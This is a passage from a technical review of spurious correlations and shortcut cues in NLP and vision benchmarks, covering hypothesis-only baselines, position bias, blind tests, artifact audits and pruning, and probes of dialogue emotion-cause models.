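| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, high overlap | 97.1% | 93.6% |

If overlap alone drove the answers, the gap should be about as large in both sets. But HANS's non-entailed pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors". Part of what looks like reliance on overlap may therefore be unfamiliarity with the grammar.

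In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, so overlap was uncorrelated with the label in the training data. The model still did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones, which often require world knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold. A probe could have used overlap to predict this model's answers among entailed pairs.

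### When a correlated feature counts as spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually one that isn't causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. Researchers who work on language disagree about which correlations to call spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry any information about the label, so all simple correlations are spurious. This includes even the correlation between "amazing" and a positive film review, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in negated or sarcastic sentences. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for classifying real reviews, but not for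 testing understanding.

They also show why such correlations are so hard to avoid. Suppose that a feature is uninformative in an ideal dataset with two labels, but the person collecting the data rejects an item with probability *r* whenever the feature appears with the "wrong" label. The favoured label's share among items with the feature then rises from 1/2 to 1 / (2 − *r*). With *r* = 0.1 that is only 52.6%, but the bias doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and it becomes easier to detect. Their test statistic is

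z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected by chance and *n* the number of times the feature occurs. Here z is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences and 5.3 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all 28,000 words in SNLI and found a very large number of artifacts, including words as bland as "for" and "to".

By this standard, S is spurious no matter why it correlates with Y. The definition is easy to apply because it requires only counts, but it puts very different features in the same category, and trying to remove them all has a drawback. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that too much balancing discards meaningful signal, while too little leaves spurious correlations in the dataset.

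*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature would change the label, a distinction the broad definition does not make. In a toy set of restaurant reviews, pizza tends to get praise and sushi criticism. Each matching pair (pizza with praise, sushi with criticism) has probability (1 + α)/4, and each mismatched pair has probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, the dish agrees with the sentiment 80% of the time, just as S agrees with Y, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change the sentiment.

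A feature can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose reviews use "was" and "wasn't" equally often with "delicious" and "disappointing". Neither the verb nor the adjective alone then predicts the sentiment, though changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that recognising the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. This seems right, and it means that a gold-label audit alone is not enough to establish that a feature is a shortcut.

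Joshi and colleagues add a distinction that matters for experiments, between a feature's necessity and its sufficiency for a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both. In "The differential will not grow", the word "not" is necessary for the sentence to contradict a premise about growth, but it isn't sufficient, because adding "not" doesn't always create a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious because both have low sufficiency, but even an ideal model has to use "not".

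Most structural variables, like the director's name, can probably be changed without changing the correct answer. Padding an item with irrelevant words, for example, changes its length but not its answer. Changing the overlap between premise and hypothesis, however, can change the answer. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher" lowers the overlap but also makes the hypothesis neutral. A perfect model's output would change too, so the change would not be evidence of a shortcut. A fair edit has to lower the overlap and keep the label, for example by using a synonym. Distance in a conversation may be an intermediate case, since moving a remark can change what it could plausibly have caused.

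Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the requirement for the model instead of the label. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to a cue Z if *f*(X(z)) = *f*(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had the cue been z and all else the same. Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally occurring text, so they work out what invariance implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on how the labels arose:

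- If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the review, an invariant model's outputs are independent of the cue among items with the same label. Conditional recoverability should be 0.50.
- If the text shapes the label, as with readers' votes on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links cue and label, the outputs are independent of the cue altogether. Even plain recoverability should be 0.50.

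In a third case, the text affects the label, but the association comes from how items were selected. If that association is purely spurious, the conditional test applies again.

SNLI is closest to the star-rating case, because its workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. Model A's 0.80 is harmless there, but it would be a warning in the helpfulness case. If books attract both cheerful reviews and generous voters, a model that predicts the votes perfectly must be picking up the cheerfulness or a proxy for it.

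Model E is invariant to length but has a conditional AUC of 0.94, which seems to break the rule. The rule assumes that once the label is fixed, the cue is unrelated to the content the model uses, but difficulty can connect them. A high conditional AUC is therefore evidence of dependence only to the extent that the researcher can rule out differences in difficulty.

A conditional AUC of 0.50 doesn't prove invariance either. Veitch and colleagues point out that invariance requires the output for each item to stay the same when the cue changes, whereas independence only constrains the distribution of outputs. A model could change its answer on every item and still score 0.50, if as many answers moved towards "yes" as towards "no". *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes weaker definitions that require only the distribution to stay the same.

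Invariance matters in practice because the link between cue and label can change. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) uses the theorem to show that when outputs are independent of the cue given the label, a change in that link doesn't affect the model's error rate, provided the labels stay equally common. If S agreed with Y on only 20% of items, A and B would keep their accuracies of 100% and 90%, while C would fall to 20% and D to 60%. E would also fall to 60%, but only if the items that go against the cue were still harder.

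### Why a low score does not clear a model

A probe can also fail to predict the outputs of a model that depends heavily on structure. Suppose a model answers long items correctly and short ones incorrectly, and says "yes" to 100 of the 500 items in each group. S then carries no information about its answers, and the probe's AUC is 0.50. But changing an item's length would reverse the model's answer. Conditional recoverability would detect this dependence, because among items with the same gold label, the model's answers follow length perfectly. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that a model judging where an AI agent went wrong can depend on a cue without following it, so it helps to measure accuracy as well as whether answers follow the cue.

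Both measures miss other dependencies because these involve a combination of features. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this for gold labels by adding one of three code words to each SNLI premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. The pair of words determined the label, but each word occurred with all three labels. A model could therefore get every example right from the pair but do no better than chance from either word alone.

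A feature-only probe can fail even when structure fully determines a model's answers. For example, a model might answer "yes" to items that are short and early or long and late, and "no" to the rest. If all four combinations are equally common, neither length nor position alone predicts its answers. A logistic regression on the two features would score 0.50 unless the researcher added a term for their combination, and even a random forest would miss the pattern if the data omitted either feature.

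Feng and colleagues also found a natural example. A BERT classifier given only SNLI's hypotheses was 70.1% accurate, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model missed. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", while the model with the added noun correctly predicted "contradiction". In similar training items, the premise described a child smiling at a camera and the hypothesis said the child was crying.

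Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable for "camera", because people tend to smile at cameras and the word is therefore weak evidence about the scene. Either way, the hypothesis-only baseline did not detect a simple pattern that a full model could use.

Ravuru and Srivastava met the same limit when they searched RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between AI responses, for surface patterns that predict which response people prefer. They found such patterns, including length and formatting, in five of its six parts. In the remaining part, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. They note that this part may have no surface signal, or may have one that their patterns could not express.

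## Audits that predict a benchmark's gold labels

A gold-label audit doesn't need a model to test, so a benchmark's designers can run one before release. Published audits have used very different inputs, from every word of a hypothesis to only the position of a clause, and the meaning of a high score depends on the inputs used.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

Three papers from 2018 showed that a classifier can often predict the gold labels of NLI items without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which used only words and adjacent word pairs, got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. Contradictions in SNLI often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping". "Sleeping" signals contradiction because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the premise describes. "Cat" also suggests contradiction, probably because many of the photos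 the premises describe show dogs. "Outdoors" and "animal" suggest entailment, and the guidelines' example about two dogs in a field may have prompted workers to use both words. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier's accuracy comes from many small habits in the workers' writing.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), by Poliak and colleagues, applied the same test to ten NLI datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model significantly outperformed always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues recommend comparing every new NLI model with a version given only the hypotheses.

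*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) set up the audit as a significance test whose null hypothesis, unusually, was that the labels are predictable from the hypothesis sentences. A Naive Bayes classifier's results on SNLI did not reject it. This is weak evidence on its own, but the accuracies in the other two papers leave little doubt that the labels are predictable.

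These are partial-input baselines, not feature-only predictors, because the classifier receives the hypothesis's words and can use their meaning. Surface features alone predict the labels less well. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used six features of the hypothesis, including its length and number of negations, and got an AUC of 0.59 on SNLI and 0.64 on MNLI.

If a hypothesis-only model gets 67%, a full model that also gets 67% has not shown that it can compare two sentences. Full models may still use the premise when the baseline is high, and Srikanth and Rudinger later found that they do.

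A full model can also score close to the baseline because the test is too hard for it. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Nie and colleagues, introduced a benchmark built in three rounds. A RoBERTa model trained on it got 43.3% in round two and 43.0% in round three, while a hypothesis-only version got 42.6% and 41.5%. The same full model got about 86% on MNLI, which suggests that poor training data did not cause the low scores. The paper concludes that the test items were too difficult for the best models of the time. In round one, the full model got 71.3% and the hypothesis-only version was 20 points behind.

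### When position alone finds the answer

Ding and Kejriwal (2020), in *An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias*, came much closer to a pure test of structure. They audited a benchmark for emotion-cause extraction, which is related to the task Pan and colleagues probed but uses news text instead of conversations. The benchmark has 2,105 passages from a Chinese news site. Each passage consists of several clauses, one of which expresses an emotion, and the system has to find the clause that gives the cause. In one passage, a man drives a woman to buy daily necessities, and the next clause says that this touched her.

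The cause is in the clause just before the emotion in 54.45% of cases and in the same clause as the emotion in another 23.58%. Ding and Kejriwal used this distribution to choose one clause per passage without looking at the text. They scored the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed causes that are right) and recall (the share of true causes found). They then reduced the number of examples with the most common positions until four positions were about equally frequent, and reran three neural models.

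| Method | F1, original data | F1, position-balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.543 | 0.240 |
| Best older baseline (rules, common-sense knowledge and machine learning) | 0.560 | not tested |
| PAE (neural) | 0.684 | 0.385 |
| PAE-DGL (neural) | 0.721 | 0.410 |
| RTHN (neural) | 0.762 | 0.545 |

The position-only score doesn't quite fit the method described, which samples each clause's position at random from the overall distribution. A sampled position would match the true one about 37% of the time, the chance that two independent draws agree (0.5445² + 0.2358² + …), so F1 should be about 0.37. Always choosing the preceding clause would give about 0.55, much closer to the reported 0.543. The conclusion about the benchmark holds either way, because neither method uses the text and the reported score nearly matches those from years of work on rules and hand-made features.

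Ding and Kejriwal also conclude that the neural models score highly mainly because of position, not an understanding of the text. The evidence for this is weaker. All three models lost a lot of accuracy on the balanced data, but so did the position-only rule. RTHN's lead over that rule grew from 0.22 to 0.30, and the other two models' leads barely changed, so the models must get a good deal from the text. The balanced dataset also has only 779 passages, and Ding and Kejriwal did not compare it with a random subset of the same size, so some of the drop may be due to less training data.

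The three models take relative position as an input, so their designers intended them to use it. The pattern is also a real feature of news writing. Ding and Kejriwal found that cue words such as "because", "make" and "hear" account for about half of the causes in the preceding clause. A tool for extracting causes from Chinese news should probably use position, but the benchmark can't show how well the tool would do on text where position is less informative.

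### Learnable patterns and prior knowledge

In benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, the partial-input baseline is a "blind" test, in which the model gets the question but not the image or video. A model can pass by using facts from its earlier training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or by using a pattern it has learned in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are the right answer in none of the 42 that mention them.

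The Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues separates the two by training on the test set:

1. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, answers every question without any training on the benchmark.
2. The researchers fine-tune and test the model by five-fold cross-validation, training it on the questions, answer options and gold answers.
3. They subtract the score in step 1 from the cross-validated score.

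The score in step 1 reflects the model's prior knowledge, and the gain reflects what the model could learn from the benchmark's regularities. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the right option. For numerical questions, close answers get partial credit.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o's accuracy without images |
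|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | not reported |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates, have by far the largest gains. MMMU's questions demand a lot of specialist knowledge. GPT-4o could answer more than half of its multiple-choice questions without the image, but training Qwen2-7B on the other folds barely improved its blind score. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat. Both results suggest that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge.

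Either way, a correct answer isn't evidence that the model used the image. Designers can fix VSI-Bench's counting questions by varying the answers, but that won't help with a question that a model can answer from its training text. Such a question has to depend on something that only its image shows.

A blind test without training would not have shown the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar, whose designers selected questions that require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scores about 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, which is close to guessing. Training raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

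Some of these figures are less precise than they look. On MMMU, the gain is 5.4 points when measured by accuracy instead of probability. On CV-Bench, the gain varied from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the run or changed the folds. The VSI-Bench result was steadier and fell only to 17.0 when they kept all the questions about a scene in one fold.

The second version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest trained on hand-made features. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the forest scores 61.4, against 29.9 for a baseline that uses answer frequencies. Nearly all of that performance comes from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. For example, dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 cm and vary little in size, so a designer could drop the questions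 about them or find dishwashers of more unusual sizes. Because the forest uses object names and statistics of the gold answers, it isn't a feature-only predictor in the strict sense.

The same question about dishwashers could count as a learnable pattern for one model and as prior knowledge for another. Most people know roughly how tall a dishwasher is, and a stronger language model might answer correctly before any training. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, the two models' rankings of questions by gain had a Spearman correlation of only 0.58.

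### Traces of how the items were made

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues computed six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges with words such as "might", its word count, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. A logistic regression on these features, without the questions, separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%.

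Most of this comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and without the two negation features the AUC falls to 0.592. Those features detect particular words, so only part of the result is about observable structure. Namjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that it's natural to start with "No" when correcting a misconception. Still, a model could do better than chance on this test by preferring answers that sound like corrections.

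HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, has a much simpler flaw. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. The six features give an AUC of 0.973, which drops to 0.544 without the length-related ones. Another benchmark, HaluBench, includes 10,000 items copied from HaluEval QA, and the AUC on those is 0.971. HaluEval QA was the worst of the 13 other benchmarks that Namjoo and colleagues audited. Among the lowest AUCs were 0.525 for BoolQ and 0.509 for PIQA, which rule out only the cues that the six features can capture.

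In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark and found an even stronger link between its labels and how they built it. The benchmark contains 3,000 short stretches of dialogue, and the task is to label an AI's response as harmful, neutral or productive. The harmful responses can sound kind. In one, a user says exhaustion makes them feel useless, and the assistant gently agrees that they may be "limited".

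Han and colleagues trained three simple classifiers to predict the labels. They report macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores.

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Construction metadata (source dataset, origin of the label, template family and similar fields) | 0.995 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Style counts (length, number of turns, punctuation and similar variables) | 0.62 to 0.66 |

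The 0.995 obtained from metadata shows that the way an item was made almost completely determines its label. This figure is the least informative about models, because a model that reads only the dialogue can't use metadata. The word counts matter more in practice because they show that this construction left traces in the text. The best classifier that Han and colleagues built for the task, which uses estimates of the user's emotions and distorted beliefs, scored 0.935. That is no better than counting words, so the score is not evidence that the classifier recognises harmful advice.

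### Pruning and rebuilding

Gururangan and colleagues warn that fixing a benchmark by deleting the items that the audit predicts correctly can create new artifacts. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. They suggest that balancing artifacts across the labels may be better than eliminating them.

Later methods deal with this by repeating the audit as they go. Audit-Prune, the procedure of Namjoo and colleagues, fits the six-feature classifier and gives each pair of answers a score:

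bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δz_f|

Here β_f is the classifier's coefficient for feature *f*, and Δz_f is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. A pair whose true answer has more negations than its false one therefore gets a high score. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits everything and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC back above 0.53.

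Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. The refitting matters, because when the researchers scored the pairs only once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The 0.528 is somewhat optimistic because the procedure chose pairs to lower it. Pruning also changed the mix of topics, keeping only one of the ten politics questions but 78 of the 100 in the general "misconceptions" category.

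Removing any items changes a benchmark, so pruning should be compared with removing the same number at random. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight language models on the full and pruned versions of TruthfulQA, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915. For random subsets of 476 pairs, the average correlation was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets fell below 0.915. Pruning therefore changed the ranking slightly more than random removal usually does, but the difference could be due to chance. The models may not have been using the cues, or they may all have benefited about equally. They were fairly old and small, ranging from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B.

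Brown and colleagues instead looked at the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, which should widen if pruning removes questions that don't need it. They wrote filters by hand that deleted 54% of VSI-Bench, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. For LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on similar questions, the results were:

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
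|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Pruned by hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random removal of 54% (average) | not reported | not reported | 12.4 |

An automated procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, repeatedly removes a batch of the questions with the highest audit scores and reruns the audit. When it removed 54% of the questions of each type, the gap was 14.1, which was better than random removal but worse than the filters. A milder run that removed 19.5% of the questions made no real difference. The filters themselves widened the gap substantially for only two of seven models, the two with the highest initial blind scores.

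The automated procedure should have little to remove on MMMU, and the result matched that expectation. Deleting 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals.

The choice of audit also strongly affects which questions are removed. On VSI-Bench, the language-model version selected 200 questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000, but they had only 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected from random selection. So pruning makes a benchmark less predictable to the audit used, but a different audit may still predict many of the remaining answers.

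Han and colleagues rebuilt their mental-health benchmark from scratch instead of pruning it. They paired each of 500 user contexts with a harmful, a neutral and a productive response. All three types of response average 62 tokens and three sentences, and each source dataset contributes equally to every label. The new task is to tell harmful responses from the rest. A classifier using only metadata now gets a macro-F1 of 0.400, exactly what it would get by always answering "not harmful". Classifiers using only style counts or only word counts get 0.483 and 0.503, respectively.

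Their own method scored 0.649 on the new benchmark. The tasks differ, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.935, but it is better evidence of ability because word counts no longer do as well. The method's lead over a generic text-embedding classifier, which scored 0.601, is small for a test set of 306 responses.

### Whether models use what an audit finds

The original mental-health benchmark is exploitable, but some models did not exploit it. Han and colleagues tested five evaluators based on language models, which scored between 0.26 and 0.60, far below the 0.92 or more achieved using word counts. These evaluators had not trained on the benchmark's labels, so they had not learned which label went with which pattern in the text.

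Models can learn such patterns without seeing the test set if their training data comes from the same process. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates but using different scenes. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the text alone was enough for nearly all of the improvement. The model might still use the video when it has one, but the higher score is poor evidence that it got better at understanding space.

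Namjoo and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using the internal representations of nine language and embedding models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the surface cues reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". Guessing would get 50% of these pairs right. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% after training on the full benchmark, 24.2% on average after training on random subsets of 476 pairs, and 45.0% after training on the pruned version.

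Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the pruned version, and none changed significantly on a second set of 131 pairs written without regard to these cues. Difficulty can't explain the improvement, because every classifier was tested on the same reversed pairs, which may be unusually hard to read. This is good evidence that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn its surface cues, but it doesn't show that a language model uses them when it is tested on the benchmark without being trained on it.

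Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs of shortcut use in 44 language models from 11 developers. Their simple classifiers predicted the gold labels with a kappa above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying. They then compared each language model's accuracy on the items the classifier got right and on those it got wrong. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 after correction for multiple tests. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five developers.

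Pacchiardi and colleagues call these findings inconclusive because the predictable items may just be easier. They doubt this explanation, since easier items should have helped every developer's models. But they point out that they had only two models for many developers, tested on five benchmarks, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They say researchers would have to manipulate the items to find out whether the models use the word patterns.

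## Predicting emotion-cause models from dialogue structure

Pan and colleagues fitted probes to emotion-cause models to test the models' outputs directly. Their study also includes a stress test and a matched comparison on the same kinds of model, which help interpret the probes' success.

### The conversations and their labels

The conversations come from ConvECPE, a dataset that Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ECPEC*. It contains 151 two-person conversations with 7,433 turns. Each turn has an emotion tag, and annotators marked one to three causes for each of the 5,725 turns that aren't neutral. A turn can be its own cause, as in "I am not feeling good. I've been out of work." These self-pairs make up 29% of the marked emotion-cause pairs.

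Two annotators marked causes independently, and Li and colleagues kept only those that both had marked. They brought in a third annotator when the two had no cause in common, which happened for 17% of the emotional turns. If one turn led to a second, which then led to the emotion, the annotators gave priority to the second as the more direct cause.

Pan and colleagues used a yes/no version of the task, which is to decide whether a candidate turn caused the emotion in a target turn. The candidate is either the target itself or an earlier turn. Cutting the conversations into stretches of about 18 turns gives 86,075 such pairs, of which the original annotators had marked 9,145 (10.6%) as causes. Pan and colleagues then assigned each pair one of three roles.

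| Role | Meaning | Pairs | Originally "yes" | Originally "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | the candidate directly triggered the emotion | 8,635 | 8,316 | 319 |
| Context | the candidate helps explain the emotion but didn't trigger it | 4,346 | 805 | 3,541 |
| Neither | the candidate does not help explain the emotion | 73,094 | 24 | 73,070 |

In one conversation, a customer complains angrily about automated systems after an agent apologises for the customer's hard time. The apology helps a reader make sense of the frustration but doesn't trigger it, so the pair counts as context.

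OpenAI's Codex proposed the roles, and members of the team reviewed the cases most likely to be wrong. Most of the "neither" labels (70,649) are defaults for pairs that nobody proposed for another role. In a blind check of 330 cases chosen to be difficult, any two of the three annotators agreed 82% of the time on average.

Pan and colleagues mainly argue that yes/no labels leave out context, so a high score can show at most that a model has found a trigger, not that it has explained the emotion. One yes/no model was indeed unsure about context pairs, which make up 5.0% of all pairs but 9.8% of the twentieth on which it was least certain. Their argument about labels would hold even if no model used a shortcut. The probe addresses a separate concern, that the scores partly reflect convenient structure in the dialogue.

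### The probe and its results

Pan and colleagues probed four models trained on the original yes/no labels. All four use the language model RoBERTa for the text, and three add features from the audio, the video or both. The probe's inputs were the distance between the two turns, their position, the relation between the speakers, the two emotion tags, dialogue metadata, length buckets and word overlap.

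They also trained the same four designs on the three roles and fitted probes that predict when these models answer "context". The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model's inputs | Cause decisions, AUC | Cause scores, R² | Cause scores, Spearman | Context decisions, AUC | Context scores, R² | Context scores, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.855 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.855 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
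| Text and audio | 0.851 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.844 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Text and video | 0.850 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.830 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.833 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The R² values for context are very imprecise. Their standard deviations across the three runs are 0.12 to 0.16, each more than half the corresponding R².

Pan and colleagues are concerned that a yes/no evaluation can reward pairs that merely look plausible, but they don't conclude that the models ignore the dialogue.

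### Base rates, folds and emotion tags

The probes matched 79% to 80% of the cause decisions, which is almost certainly worse than always predicting "no". Pan and colleagues don't report how often the models output "yes", but the F1 scores of one yes/no model and the rate at which such models accept context pairs imply that it is between 9% and 12% of the time. Always predicting "no" would therefore match about nine decisions in ten. The context probes have the same problem. They matched 75% to 77% of decisions, but the text-only model labeled roughly 6% of pairs "context" and the model with all three inputs roughly 8%.

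Pan and colleagues cross-validated the probes but don't state whether they kept each conversation in a single fold. The README of *IEMO-MECP*, the study's code release, lists scripts for training models and drawing figures but none for the probes. Each conversation supplies 570 pairs on average, spread over about three stretches, so even grouping folds by stretch would put parts of the same conversation in both training and test data.

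The damage is probably small if the probes were logistic regressions, because a weighted sum of a few features can't memorise much. It could be larger if the dialogue metadata identifies individual conversations.

The emotion tags are a more serious problem, because they summarise content and the neutral tag also reveals the gold label. Li and colleagues' annotators marked no causes for neutral turns, so every pair with a neutral target has the label "no". Pan and colleagues define their pairs as having only emotional targets, but they count 7,433 self-pairs, one for every turn in ConvECPE, including 1,708 neutral turns.

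A model that recognises a neutral turn from its words and rejects pairs with that turn as the target is doing the task properly, but the probe can predict those rejections from the "neutral" tag. If a model never accepted a pair with a neutral target, and neutral turns were spread evenly through the conversations, that tag alone would give the probe an AUC of about 0.63.

### Comparing the outputs with the gold labels

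Pan and colleagues did not run a gold-label audit with the same features, so we can't tell directly what AUC an accurate model would produce. The closest result they report is from a logistic regression that predicts the three roles from distance alone. Here are its F1 scores beside those of models trained on the roles.

| Method | Cause | Context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 47.4 | 22.0 | 75.5 |
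| Text | 40.3 | 17.2 | 88.8 |
| Text, audio and video | 40.9 | 16.9 | 87.4 |
| M³HG, the strongest model | 56.7 | 26.8 | 90.3 |

Distance alone predicts the gold labels well, and it beats all four probed designs on both causes and context. Clause position was similarly predictive in the news passages that Ding and Kejriwal audited. Some of the probes' success may therefore reflect patterns in the labels. The table also shows that the probed designs are weak. Pan and colleagues tested three stronger systems, including M³HG, on the three roles but didn't probe them, and a probe might predict their answers less well.

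A calculation can partly replace the missing audit. Suppose that a model's errors have nothing to do with the probe's features. The AUC for predicting the model's decisions is then

AUC = ½ + (*p* − *q*)(*A* − ½)

where *p* is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, *q* is the share of its "no" answers that should have been "yes", and *A* is the AUC the same predictions would get on the gold labels. For Model B in the invented benchmark, this gives ½ + (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.3 = 0.74, the same as before.

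The four yes/no models have F1 scores of 37 to 38. Together with the estimated rate of "yes" answers, these scores put *p* near 0.4 and *q* near 0.07. If the models' mistakes were unrelated to the probe's features, the AUC could not exceed about 0.67, even if the features predicted the gold labels perfectly (*A* = 1). The probes got 0.83 to 0.86, so the mistakes must follow the features, which the AUCs alone would not show.

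Adding the gold label to the probe gives a small gain for all four models, about 0.003 in AUC and 0.02 to 0.03 in R². This label is the original yes/no judgement that the models learned to reproduce, although Pan and colleagues describe it as inherited metadata.

A probe with the label as its only feature would get an AUC of about 0.67, by the same formula, so the models' frequent errors don't fully explain the small gain. The label is informative on its own but adds little once the probe has the other features. Among pairs with similar features, these models seem to accept true causes only slightly more often than non-causes.

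Pan and colleagues don't state which pairs they used for the probes. These may have included training pairs, since they scored all 86,075 pairs for a separate analysis, and 62% of those were training pairs. But if the models had memorised their training labels and the probes had used those pairs, adding the label should have raised the AUC by much more than it did.

Adding the yes/no label made no real difference for the context decisions. It isn't the gold label for these decisions, because context pairs occur on both sides of the original yes/no split. The role label would have been the right one to add.

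These results don't establish that the models depend on distance or overlap, because nearby non-causes may be harder to reject. The annotation process makes this quite likely. A nearby turn could be labelled a non-cause if only one of the two annotators marked it as a cause, and so could an indirect cause if a more direct one was chosen instead. When a model accepts such a turn as a cause, a trained annotator might have done the same.

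### The stress test

The stress test compares three groups of unedited pairs from the test set: "neither" pairs that are close together and share words, causes far from their targets, and context pairs whose original label was "no". The ranges cover the four yes/no models.

| Group | Pairs | Average distance | Average word overlap | Average score | Accepted as causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby non-causes that share words | 1,489 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.29–0.30 | 28.3–29.4% |
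| Distant causes | 92 | 9.6 | 0.07 | 0.14–0.15 | 10.5–11.6% |
| Context, originally "no" | 854 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.11–0.12 | 7.2–9.4% |

All four models rank the groups in the same order. Pan and colleagues conclude that the scores can favour convenient pairs over better-supported ones that are structurally harder. The context group adds little evidence against the models, because "no" is the correct answer for those pairs under the models' training labels. The important comparison is between the nearby non-causes and the 92 distant causes.

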